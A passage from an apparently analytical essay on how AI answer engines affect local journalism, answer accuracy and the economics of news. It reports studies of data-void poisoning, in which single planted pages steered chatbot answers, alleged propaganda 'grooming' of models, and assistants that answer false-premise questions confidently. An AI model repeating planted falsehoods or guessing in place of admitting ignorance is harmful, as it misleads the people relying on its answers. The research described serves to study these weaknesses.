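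They could then apply difference-in-differences, the method behind the Wikipedia estimate. Suppose exposed papers cut 8% of their reporters each year before the launch and 12% each year afterwards, while less exposed papers' annual cuts rose from 7% to 8%. The researchers would attribute three percentage points of the exposed papers' annual cuts to AI answers, provided the cuts in both groups had followed parallel trends for years before the launch.

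The groups would need to be alike in other ways, especially in how much they depend on print. Papers that earn little online have little to lose from AI answers but suffered most from the price of newsprint in 2026. Researchers who ignored this could find both groups cutting staff equally and wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. They would also have to match papers by owner, debt and local income, and allow for any public subsidies. Papers with no website would be a useful check, because lost clicks can't harm them directly. If they cut reporters as quickly as similar papers that depend on search, AI answers would be an unlikely explanation for the cuts.

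Medill's forecasts could provide another comparison. Since 2023 its researchers have used a model to estimate which counties are likely to lose their last source of news. They could rebuild the model using only information from before May 2024 and compare the number of new news deserts it predicts for 2026 with the actual number. If it predicted 10 and 26 appeared, something new would have to explain the other 16, though this test alone couldn't show whether the cause was AI or something else, such as the cost of newsprint.

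An experiment would give stronger evidence, but it couldn't use the design Agarwal and Sen used to study clicks. If Google hid overviews from randomly chosen people, every newspaper would have some readers who saw them and some who didn't, so no newsroom would be unaffected. Google could instead turn overviews off in randomly chosen metropolitan areas, because a local paper's readers mostly live in one place. The experiment would have to run for several years, since papers lose subscribers gradually and often cut reporters by not replacing those who leave. It would also need hundreds of papers, because if newsrooms with three reporters shrank by 3% on average, most of them would lose no one.

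## What answers contain when nobody has reported

Losing reporters makes models less accurate only if answer engines still answer when a search finds no reliable account, so the fourth claim depends on whether they do.

### A question nobody has covered

Suppose the town's newspaper no longer has a council reporter. A year after closing the library branch, the council votes to sell the building to a housing developer. In a closed session, members hear that a community group offered more money but needed six months to raise it. The next day a resident asks an answer engine why the council sold the library.

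The system might decline to answer, perhaps adding that the council usually publishes its minutes after a few weeks. This is true and fairly helpful, although the minutes may leave out the closed session.

If the system answers from training data instead, it may draw on an article from the year before, which correctly reported the council's promise to keep the building for community use. The resident then reads that the council has no plans to sell.

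A search could also find two press releases. In one, the developer describes the homes it will build, and in the other, the council calls the sale good value for taxpayers. The answer engine summarises both and links to them. Every sentence in the answer may be accurate, but the resident doesn't learn about the higher offer. This answer would pass an accuracy test, so a model could score as well as before while residents learned less about their council.

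Or the search might find only a forum post claiming that the mayor's brother bought the building. The system could repeat the claim, attribute it to "some residents", or warn that nobody has confirmed it.

### Errors when the reporting exists

Answer engines make mistakes even about well-covered events, so not every wrong answer is due to missing reporting. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of these mistakes. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

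The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, usually because the cited page didn't support the claim or the answer had no source. Gemini raised that figure a lot, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of all answers, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%.

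The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for readers, and they had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Still, many of the errors were plain. Three assistants named Francis as Pope in late May, after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. An assistant that misses one of the most widely reported events of the year could easily miss a policy change at a town council.

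Answers were worse when the facts had changed quickly. 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, so the EBU report compares the two rounds using only the BBC's answers. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, a clear improvement. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the rounds had only 362 and 237 answers, so that difference could be chance.

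The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Developers have replaced the models tested in the EBU's audit, and the best chatbots in the February 2026 BBC test got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right. The audit is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes answer engines make than of how often they make them now.

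### Fewer refusals

By 2025, assistants almost never declined to answer. In the full EBU audit, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini "fails to answer the question with a simple and accurate 'we don't know'".

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has recorded the same change. Its regular audit gives ten chatbots prompts about false claims spreading online. Some prompts ask neutrally and others assume the claim is true, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes. In August 2024 the chatbots gave no answer to 31% of the prompts. A year later they answered every prompt, and the share of replies repeating the false claim had nearly doubled, to about a third.

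This overstates how much worse the chatbots got. They had stopped refusing to answer, so people got more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The share of correct replies must have risen from about half to about two-thirds. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the error rate rose from roughly a quarter to a third.

Web search contributed to the errors. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots were confusing long-established newspapers with Russian propaganda sites with similar names. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting one propaganda network directly, it began citing the network's social media posts. NewsGuard's own website now gives the overall rate as 28.79%.

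A more recent test had better results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

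The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results below them. Google's debunked most of the stories, while Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that such questions are rare. The objection is fair, because 30 questions about foreign propaganda can't show how often people get false answers in normal use.

All 15 stories in this test already had a NewsGuard fact-check, so the chatbots had to choose between a false account and a true one. That is easier than answering when only the false one exists. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

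### Propaganda and thin coverage

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It suspected that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with articles for them to copy. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested data voids as another explanation. A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material, so a chatbot may cite propaganda because nothing better is available.

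The researchers used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, five matched obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked. They gave each prompt to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, four times in each place, and collected 416 answers.

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 responded to NewsGuard's prompts, 20 to prompts about obscure details, and none to prompts about well-known claims. If Russia had succeeded in grooming the models generally, Pravda sites should have turned up in answers about well-known claims too.

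The 416 answers are weaker evidence for data voids than their number might suggest. The researchers repeated the same 13 prompts many times, and almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The narrow prompts also resembled Pravda's own stories, so a search engine might have returned those stories because the words matched, even if better sources existed.

According to Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, a later audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also concluded that gaps in information let propaganda into AI answers. But chatbots in that audit linked to pro-Kremlin sources far more often on NATO and the prospects for peace talks than on Ukrainian refugees. Journalists cover NATO and peace talks heavily, so a shortage of reporting can't be the whole explanation.

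A planted false story also faces less competition on a subject nobody covers. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this with 56 subjects that had little reliable coverage. They published a single page about each and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material from the page appeared in 31% of the answers. When an answer used or cited the page, the system added a warning 26.8% of the time, and asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

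This is the best available evidence for the fourth claim, because the researchers knew there was almost nothing else to find. It also suggests that one page on a local website might be enough to mislead people about a library sale, without a foreign propaganda network. But the test shows what can happen when somebody fills a gap on purpose, and most gaps in local news probably attract no such effort.

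In some countries the government supplies the missing coverage. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million articles from state media. AI systems that searched this collection gave answers that were less factual and varied more between languages. The effect was strongest for outlets aimed at foreign audiences. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders found that commercial chatbots also provided content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

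It is less clear whether answer engines use poor sources more than ordinary search does. Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked to significantly more low-credibility sources, but NPR found that AI answers and ordinary results linked to state media at mostly similar rates.

### Languages that searches miss

The BBC test used questions from six regional services, and every chatbot did worst on those from the Hindi service. Average accuracy was 79% for Hindi and 89–91% for the other five. Without the weakest model, the error rate was about 16% for Hindi and 5–8% for the others.

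The models read Hindi well, but their searches often failed to find the Hindi story. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, notes that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have strengthened the preference for English sources.

The test shows that when a chatbot can't find the right report, it often answers from a related page, with little or no sign that it has changed sources. The test doesn't measure the effect of missing reporting, because a BBC journalist had established every fact in it. But in a town without a reporter, a system might similarly answer a question about the library sale from an article about another council.

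An older test, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), also found language models weaker in under-represented languages. The models judged 61,500 professionally fact-checked claims in 30 languages.

People with no reliable news are also more likely to ask questions based on a rumour. The BBC test included altered versions of four days' questions from the US and Canada service, with one detail changed in each question, for example by attributing a remark to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored 88–96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro spotted 80% of the false details but gave the right answer only 55% of the time. If a resident asks about a rumour, such as why the mayor's brother bought the library, a model could therefore give a detailed explanation even if the purchase never happened.

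Most of these tests miss errors about events that nobody reported. To mark an answer wrong, researchers need to know the right one, and they usually get it from journalists or fact-checkers. A direct test would be expensive but simple. Researchers could attend a random sample of council meetings with no reporter present, write down what happened, and question answer engines about it the following week.

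### Model collapse

The effect of missing reporting is different from model collapse, though people sometimes confuse the two. In model collapse, models get worse because they learn from other models' output, and the cause is statistical. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model trained on those documents writes a thousand new ones in the same proportions. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 37% (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). A second model trained only on the new documents could then never learn it. Each generation of models loses more rare facts this way, while common facts last much longer.

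Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in every round.

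That experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because developers don't throw away their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In their simplest mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, successive generations contribute errors in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

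Synthetic text can still be harmful. Dohmatob and colleagues' *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) showed that even a small fraction of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers can reduce the risk by filtering out bad text, and for code or mathematics they can check the output automatically.

None of these remedies would help with the library sale. A developer can prevent collapse by keeping old human writing, but an archive from before the sale can't contain the reason for it. Even a model that avoids collapse completely could have no source for recent events.

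The two problems could still make each other worse. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that classified about 9% of new articles as partly or fully AI-generated, with the highest rates at smaller local outlets. If nobody at one of these outlets attends a council meeting, an AI-written article about it may add text to the training data but no new facts.

### Better judgement about sources

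Models could avoid most of these errors by recognising weak evidence, and they are getting better at it. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked. The chatbot found that source and summarised it in English.

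Examples like this count against the fourth claim because they suggest that answer engines may need fewer reports than human readers do. One good article in Turkish can now correct a rumour in every language, but the chatbot still needed that article. Wack and other researchers also found that models may handle false claims much better after fact-checks enter their training data, so a model's ability to judge claims also depends partly on earlier reporting.

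Developers can also train models to decline more often. The EBU report cites OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which argues that common tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

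A model trained this way would decline to say why the council sold the library unless it had good evidence. The resident would still not know, but the loss of the reporter would no longer lead to a false answer. Companies may hesitate to train models to decline often, since users could switch to a competitor that always answers. Declining also wouldn't help with the press releases, which give the system plenty of evidence for an incomplete account.

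### AI systems that gather facts themselves

AI systems could also do some of the reporting. Many councils publish recordings of their meetings. Software can transcribe them all, pick out the votes and arguments, and compare them with those from earlier meetings. It can also read every planning application and contract, which few local papers ever had the staff to do. In the library case, it might flag that the council usually invites new bids when two offers are close but didn't this time. A reporter covering several towns could easily miss that.

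Sensors supply other facts, such as river levels, air pollution and earthquakes, without a human witness. The Los Angeles Times has used a program since 2014 to turn government earthquake alerts into short articles. In June 2017 the program reported a 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake as new, after researchers corrected its location in the official records and set off a new alert. A person living nearby would have known that the ground hadn't moved.

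So AI may do much of the routine work of covering a council, including some that nobody does now. If it did this cheaply in every town, answers about votes and budgets could become more accurate even as newspapers closed. That would seriously weaken the fourth claim, at least for facts in public records.

The higher offer for the library doesn't appear in any public record. An official who knows about it could lose their job for revealing it, and would need to trust whoever they told. A reporter can meet them in person, promise to keep their name secret and, under many American states' laws, refuse to identify them in court. If the official told an AI system instead, the company that runs it may keep a log of the conversation, which a court could order it to hand over. A newspaper could run its own system and delete the logs, but then the official would be trusting the newspaper's staff.

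A camera in the council chamber also records only what it is pointed at. Someone attending the meeting can see the developer talking to two members in the corridor before the vote, and can ask them about it on the way out. Software could detect a forty-minute gap in the recording and email every member to ask why, but members can easily ignore an email.

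## Economic models of the whole loop

If some facts still need a reporter, somebody has to pay for one. Economists have begun to model how losses of readers, revenue, reporters and accuracy might contribute to one another. Their models can show under what conditions these losses would level off or keep compounding. But they can't be used to predict how large the losses will be, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

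### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz published a paradox about financial markets. Suppose a trader pays $10,000 to learn that the wheat harvest has failed, then buys wheat, which pushes up the price. If prices reflected all information, every other trader could learn about the harvest from the price for free, and the first trader could never earn back the $10,000. Nobody would then pay to gather information, so prices would contain none.

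Real markets avoid this because prices reveal information imperfectly, which leaves some profit for people who gather it. Newspapers avoided it in a similar way, because their facts spread freely by word of mouth but people who wanted the full story had to open the paper, where they saw the advertisements. An answer engine that passed on every story completely and immediately would remove that reason to open the paper.

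### How much reporting publishers pay for

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, turned this idea into a model of news. It starts with Q, the stock of true information in circulation. New reporting, I, adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of it goes out of date in each period. A report that the library is open, for example, loses its value when the library closes. So:

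change in Q = I − δQ

The stock stays the same when new reporting replaces exactly what goes out of date.

In the model, people spend vI^σ minutes reading news, where I is the amount of reporting and v measures how much they value new information. Since σ is between 0 and 1, more reporting increases reading time, but with diminishing returns. If σ is 0.5, four times as much reporting only doubles reading time. Each publisher's share of those minutes equals its share of the reporting.

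Intermediaries such as answer engines and social media take a fraction λ of the reading time, called the diverted share. Publishers earn advertising income only from the remaining 1 − λ, so an extra unit of reporting earns a small publisher (1 − λ)vI^(σ−1).

Each extra unit also costs more than the one before, because a newsroom covers the easy stories first. The extra cost is cI^(ε−1), where c sets the general level of costs and ε is greater than 1. Publishers add reporting until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

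(1 − λ)vI^(σ−1) = cI^(ε−1)

Solving for I gives the rule for new reporting:

I = ((1 − λ)v/c)^(1/(ε−σ))

The exponent determines how much publishers cut reporting when people spend less time with them. If that time falls by 25% while v and c stay the same, reporting falls by 25% when ε − σ is 1, by 13% when it is 2, and by 44% when it is 0.5.

But v and c also depend on the stock. When little is known, new facts are hard to find and interpret. A reporter who has never seen a council budget won't notice that an item is missing from this year's. As the stock grows, the value of new reporting at first rises faster than its cost. Later, reporters have already found the easy stories and readers know most of what they need, so the ratio v/c falls. A spiral is possible where v/c rises with the stock, because losing some information there makes it less worthwhile to gather more.

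### A worked example

To draw their charts, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet set ε to 1.5, σ to 0.5, δ to 0.75 and v/c to Q³e^(−0.6Q). These values are illustrations, not estimates from newspaper data. They make the exponent equal to 1, so the stock is steady when:

(1 − λ)Q²e^(−0.6Q) = 0.75

Solving this equation for several diverted shares gives the following results.

| Diverted share λ | Stable stock of information | Level below which the stock shrinks to zero |
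|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.51 or more | None | Any level |

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the stable stock by about 19%, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the stock by another 30%. Just above 0.5, the stock shrinks to zero because Q²e^(−0.6Q) never exceeds 1.504, so there is no positive steady state.

Reversing the change may come too late. If λ rose to 0.6 and the stock fell to 2, bringing λ back to 0.4 would not stop the decline, because at 0.4 any stock below 2.1 keeps shrinking.

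The measured effect of AI Overviews is much smaller than the changes in this table. In the earlier example of a publisher's finances, overviews reduced its visits by about 6%. If the time people spend with publishers fell by 6%, λ would rise from 0.2 to about 0.25 and the stock would fall from 6.2 to 5.9. That time would have to fall by 38% for the stable state to disappear.

This comparison is rough, because the starting value of 0.2 is arbitrary. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also describe λ in two ways, as a share of people's time and as the share of advertising revenue that intermediaries capture. These shares are equal only if every minute earns the same advertising revenue. They list λ among the quantities researchers still need to measure.

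They also model all news as a single stock and assume that no two publishers report the same thing, so losing a rewrite counts the same as losing a town's only account. The model may therefore be more useful for a single town or subject than for a whole country.

### Better access to less information

Answer engines also make existing information easier to find and use. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet represent this ease with γ, and measure how well informed people are by γQ. If γ rises, people benefit immediately. But facts that spread quickly may earn their publishers less, so the stock of information, Q, can then shrink. In one of their charts, people end up worse informed than before γ rose.

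That doesn't happen with the numbers above. If v and c depend only on γQ, as the two economists assume in their numerical example, raising γ from 1 to 1.4 cuts the stock from 6.2 to 5.2 but lifts γQ from 6.2 to 7.3, so people are better informed despite the loss of reporting.

In *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”* (2025), Wei Li, an economist at the University of British Columbia, asked for a threshold that would show when the benefits outweigh the harm. Li also objected that without realistic parameter values, readers can't tell how large the effects are or which matter most.

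In this example, people are better informed if γ rises by a larger factor than 1 − λ falls. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts 1 − λ by a quarter, so γ has to rise by more than a third for people to be better informed. If γ rises to 1.4, γQ is about 6.4, slightly higher than before.

But this measure adds all information together, so a resident who can find tax advice more easily but can't find out why the council sold the library might still have a higher γQ.

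### Adding falsehoods

In the second version of the model, publishers can also produce false stories. A fraction ω of readers recognise and ignore them, and the rest can't tell them from true ones. A false story costs θ times as much as a true one, with θ below 1, because inventing a quotation is cheaper than getting an interview.

If both groups value news equally, the share of new stories that are false is:

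P = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1−σ))

The formula applies when ω + θ is 1 or less. Above 1, false stories don't pay and publishers produce none.

Suppose ω and σ are both 0.5. If a false story costs 0.4 times as much as a true one, 56% of new stories are false. If it costs 0.3 times as much, the share rises to 82%. The share rises this much because cheaper false stories also take readers' time away from publishers that report the truth.

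The earlier example is fragile when these values are added. With λ at 0.2 and θ at 0.4, the stable stock of truth is 4.4 instead of 6.2. With θ at 0.3, there is no positive steady state even if intermediaries take no readers.

The diverted share doesn't appear in the formula for P. In this model, losing visits reduces true and false reporting by the same proportion, so paying publishers for lost visits would not make their stories more truthful. Stories would become more truthful if lies were more expensive, for example because of legal liability.

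False stories would also disappear if readers got better at recognising lies, raising ω from 0.5 to 0.6 while θ stayed at 0.4. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presumed that AI makes lies harder to detect overall, but this is uncertain. Chatbots debunked most of the false stories in NPR and NewsGuard's test, so people who check a rumour with a chatbot might recognise more lies than before.

### Visits as evidence of quality

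A visit earns a publisher money, and it can also give a search engine evidence of the page's quality. Suppose a search for a library sale shows a newspaper's report and a poor rewrite of it. If people read the report for three minutes and leave the rewrite after five seconds, the search engine can learn to rank the report first. If they read an AI answer and open neither page, the search engine gets much less evidence about which page is better.

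In the model in *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026), lost visits remove both revenue and these signals of source quality. An AI company that gives too little weight to the future supply of content sends too few people to its sources. Information that is expensive to produce can then become "subcritical", meaning roughly that existing content generates too little support to replace itself. As an illustration, if the revenue from every 100 articles funds only 95 new ones the next year, the number falls to about 60 after ten years.

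This can happen even if publishers tell the truth, the answers are accurate and users behave rationally. It can also reinforce itself, because as search engines lose information about which sources are good, ordinary search results get worse and people rely more on AI answers.

If AI answers got worse, people might go back to newspapers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think today's AI errors already send people there, since users who don't fully trust an answer still check the source. Chan suggests that people might not go back if ordinary search gets worse at the same time, because a poor AI answer may still be the easiest way to find anything.

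Chan proposes "visitor-replacement royalties" to compensate sites for the income they lose from missed visits. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding AI Overviews produced 0.25 more organic clicks per search. If each visit were worth 1.5 cents in advertising, for example, the royalty would be about $3.75 per thousand searches with an overview, divided among the sites that lost visits.

The payment for lost clicks depends on how many people would have clicked without an AI answer. Nobody can observe this for a single search, so a company would have to keep hiding answers from a random group of users to estimate the number. It would also have to divide the money between sites, and the newspaper that broke a story might not be the site that lost the click.

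Since money can't replace the missing signals of quality, Chan also proposes audits and verified records of where information came from. Another proposal is compensation for "keystone" topics, presumably those that a lot of other information depends on.

*AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a fee for each task that a user delegates to an AI agent. In the paper's model, there is a tipping point beyond which advertising can no longer support websites. An individual publisher in the model does better by charging agents for access than by blocking them or doing nothing.

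### When people stop learning for themselves

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different mechanism, which doesn't involve publishers or advertising. It assumes that a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and when she will need the money.

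People learn mainly to solve their own problems, but their effort also adds a little to shared general knowledge. For example, a programmer who fixes an unusual fault may explain the solution online. If AI gives good advice about individual problems, people make less effort and add less to that shared knowledge.

AI advice can improve decisions at first and worsen them later. Suppose a decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general and the specific part right. Someone with an 80% chance of getting the general part right and a 50% chance of getting the specific part right succeeds 40% of the time. If AI advice raises the chance for the specific part to 90%, they succeed 72% of the time. If general knowledge later declines until the chance for the general part is 40%, they succeed 36% of the time, less often than before AI.

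General knowledge in this model also goes out of date. If X is the precision of what the community knows, then:

1/(next period's X) = 1/(X + new learning) + drift

Drift measures how much the world changes between periods. If X is 4, new learning adds 1 and drift is 0.05, X stays at 4. If AI permanently halves new learning, X gradually falls to about 2.9. In the full model it falls further, because people with less general knowledge also have less reason to study their own situation.

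Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge can collapse to zero and stay there only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%.

The 4 comes from the case where X is very small. The effort needed to maintain X is then proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. If the elasticity is 6, actual effort is proportional to X³. Halving X then cuts actual effort to an eighth but the effort needed only to a quarter, so knowledge keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is 2, halving X only halves actual effort, which leaves more than enough for knowledge to recover.

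With an elasticity above 4, knowledge also collapses from any starting point once AI advice is precise enough. Below 4, more precise advice still reduces general knowledge, but some remains at any fixed level of precision. Under the paper's assumptions, making AI more precise eventually makes people worse off on average in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider making advice less precise. But the best level could be uncomfortably close to the point of collapse. In very large communities with an elasticity of 5, the best level would be about 83% of the precision that causes collapse.

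These results depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that it probably differs between professions. Licensing rules and liability, for instance, force doctors to keep learning. Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures, and that it may help people publish what they have learned.

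They do cite some evidence for the mechanism. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites and places with restricted access to ChatGPT. But people may have moved the same discussions to private chats, so it's unclear how much knowledge the public lost.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model learns only for their own benefit. In reality, some people's main purpose is to preserve and pass on knowledge, and they would continue even if others stopped. With such people in the model, zero knowledge would no longer be a steady state. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a similar result when they add a constant supply of useful data from AI.

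Reporters are among the people Robbins says are missing, since their job is to produce public knowledge. But most of them need a salary, which they could lose through the mechanism Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe. A fixed supply of reporting from a public broadcaster would be safer. In the earlier example, one unit of publicly funded reporting per period would keep the stock at 1.3 or higher, however many readers intermediaries took.

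### Three causes and their remedies

The three mechanisms could operate at the same time, but they need different remedies.

| Model | Who produces less information | Why | What can cause a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet | News publishers | Intermediaries take readers, and false stories compete for the rest | Too large a diverted share, or lies that are too cheap |
| Chan | Publishers on the open web | Lost visits remove both income and signals of quality | Content no longer generates enough support to replace itself |
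| Acemoglu and colleagues | People learning for themselves | AI advice reduces the benefit of their own effort | Highly elastic effort combined with very precise advice |

Paying publishers would address the main problem in the first model, but it would not restore the signals that search engines lost in Chan's model or make people learn more in the third. The third model is also the least relevant to a council meeting, because few residents ever attended meetings and most learned about them from the reporter.

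### Subscriptions, reputation and payment

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave subscriptions out of their model, which probably makes publishers look more fragile than they are. Suppose that when λ is 0.2, half of a publisher's income doesn't depend on current visits but still rewards reporting in the same way. Raising λ to 0.4 then lowers the stable stock to 5.7 instead of 5.0, and the stable state disappears only when λ reaches about 0.8.

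Subscriptions offer less protection if publishers find new subscribers through search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) argues that an overview that answers a question without a click defeats subscriptions and advertising equally. That may be true for a first-time visitor, but not for someone who already subscribes.

Li also distinguishes news from research, which can earn money through patents, licences and grants. A fall in website visits would do less harm to a laboratory than to a newspaper. But Li warns that research could become more like news if people usually get scientific knowledge from AI systems instead of going to its source.

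The model also omits reputation. Its publishers choose how many false stories to produce without considering whether readers will trust them next year. In reality, a newspaper caught inventing quotations can lose subscribers for a long time, which makes lying more expensive. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment in which greater concern about AI-generated misinformation reduced trust in news generally but increased demand for the most trusted sources. Reputable publishers could therefore gain readers as false stories spread, though a newspaper would benefit less if AI answers used its work without naming it.

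The model also omits payments from AI companies, although some now pay publishers, as *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes. Suppose AI companies pay publishers a fraction r of what the diverted reading time would have earned on the publishers' own sites. Publishers' income is then proportional to 1 − (1 − r)λ. With λ at 0.4 and r at 0.5, this is 0.8, the same as with λ at 0.2 and no payments. Paying half the normal rate would therefore raise the stock from 5.0 to 6.2.

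This works only if the payment rewards new reporting. If a company paid every publisher a fixed sum, or paid the same for rewrites as for original stories, publishers would have less reason to employ reporters.

### Cheaper production

AI can also reduce the cost of producing information. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, a fall in c can fully offset a fall in 1 − λ. Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, makes this trade-off central. If AI cuts production costs by a fraction η and its appeal to users is φ, the number of active sources changes by this factor:

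1 / ((1 − η)(1 + φ))

AI's share of users is φ/(1 + φ), so the number of sources stays the same if production costs fall by the same percentage as the audience. For example, if AI takes 20% of users, costs have to fall by 20%.

Costs could easily fall by more than that for a website that rewrites other people's stories, but they would probably fall by less for a newspaper whose reporters still have to attend meetings and persuade officials to talk. The same technology could therefore keep the number of sources steady while a growing share of them copied stories instead of doing original reporting.

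Krasowski finds that when AI is weak, improving it lowers the quality of the information people use, partly because cheap production attracts poor sources. Once AI is good enough, it combines sources so well that quality rises, even above the level without AI.

The optimistic result depends on assumptions that don't suit news. If production costs stop falling but AI keeps improving, the number of sources in the model approaches zero while the quality people receive rises without limit. A system might learn to explain chemistry better and better from a few good textbooks, but it can't find out what happened in a closed council session that way. Krasowski acknowledges that the model simplifies production and AI quality, and plans to test it with browsing data.

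### Would a dominant AI firm protect its sources?

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a monopoly AI firm would consider how much it could take from publishers before they stopped producing useful material. Competing firms might not, and could cause a collapse that none of them wanted. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet mention this possibility in a footnote and leave it for later research.

Suppose keeping a newsroom open costs $1 million a year, and losing it would cost AI companies a total of $1.5 million a year because their answers would be less useful. A monopolist would pay to keep it open. If five equal companies shared the market, each would lose only $300,000, so none would pay the full cost alone. They could benefit by sharing the cost, but each would do even better if the other four paid.

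A monopolist wouldn't save every useful newsroom, though. Suppose residents value a newsroom at $3 million a year, but losing it would cost the monopolist only $200,000, because few users would notice the missing facts and those who did would have no better service to switch to. The monopolist would let it close. Competition could help if users could tell which company had better information, but a company that paid for reporting would gain little if competitors could copy the facts the next day.

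*Market Design for AI* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It models a single AI firm whose market power can lead people to create too little. The firm prefers data that represent the usual pattern, so the market weakens the incentives of original creators more than those of creators who follow common trends, an effect the paper calls an "originality penalty". If the same applies to news, a dominant firm might discourage the only account of a council's closed session more than ordinary coverage of national politics.

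Google is the closest thing to a test, because it runs the largest search engine and puts its own AI answers at the top. Agarwal and Sen argue that its control over both raises unavoidable questions about its incentives. Since the AI answers don't seem to reduce Google's advertising clicks, it could save money now by not paying for reporting, and might not notice the effect on its answers for years.

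## Attribution, links and the right to refuse

Since Google may have little reason to protect its sources, regulators have begun to set rules for how it treats them. The first rules, which don't require payment, cover how clearly Google credits publishers, how easily people can reach the original pages, and whether a publisher can keep its work out of AI answers without disappearing from search.

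### What a citation can do for a newspaper

Suppose an AI Overview about the library vote links to the local paper. Some residents may follow the link, and others may notice the paper's name and think of it when they next want local news. Anyone who doubts the answer can check it against the article.

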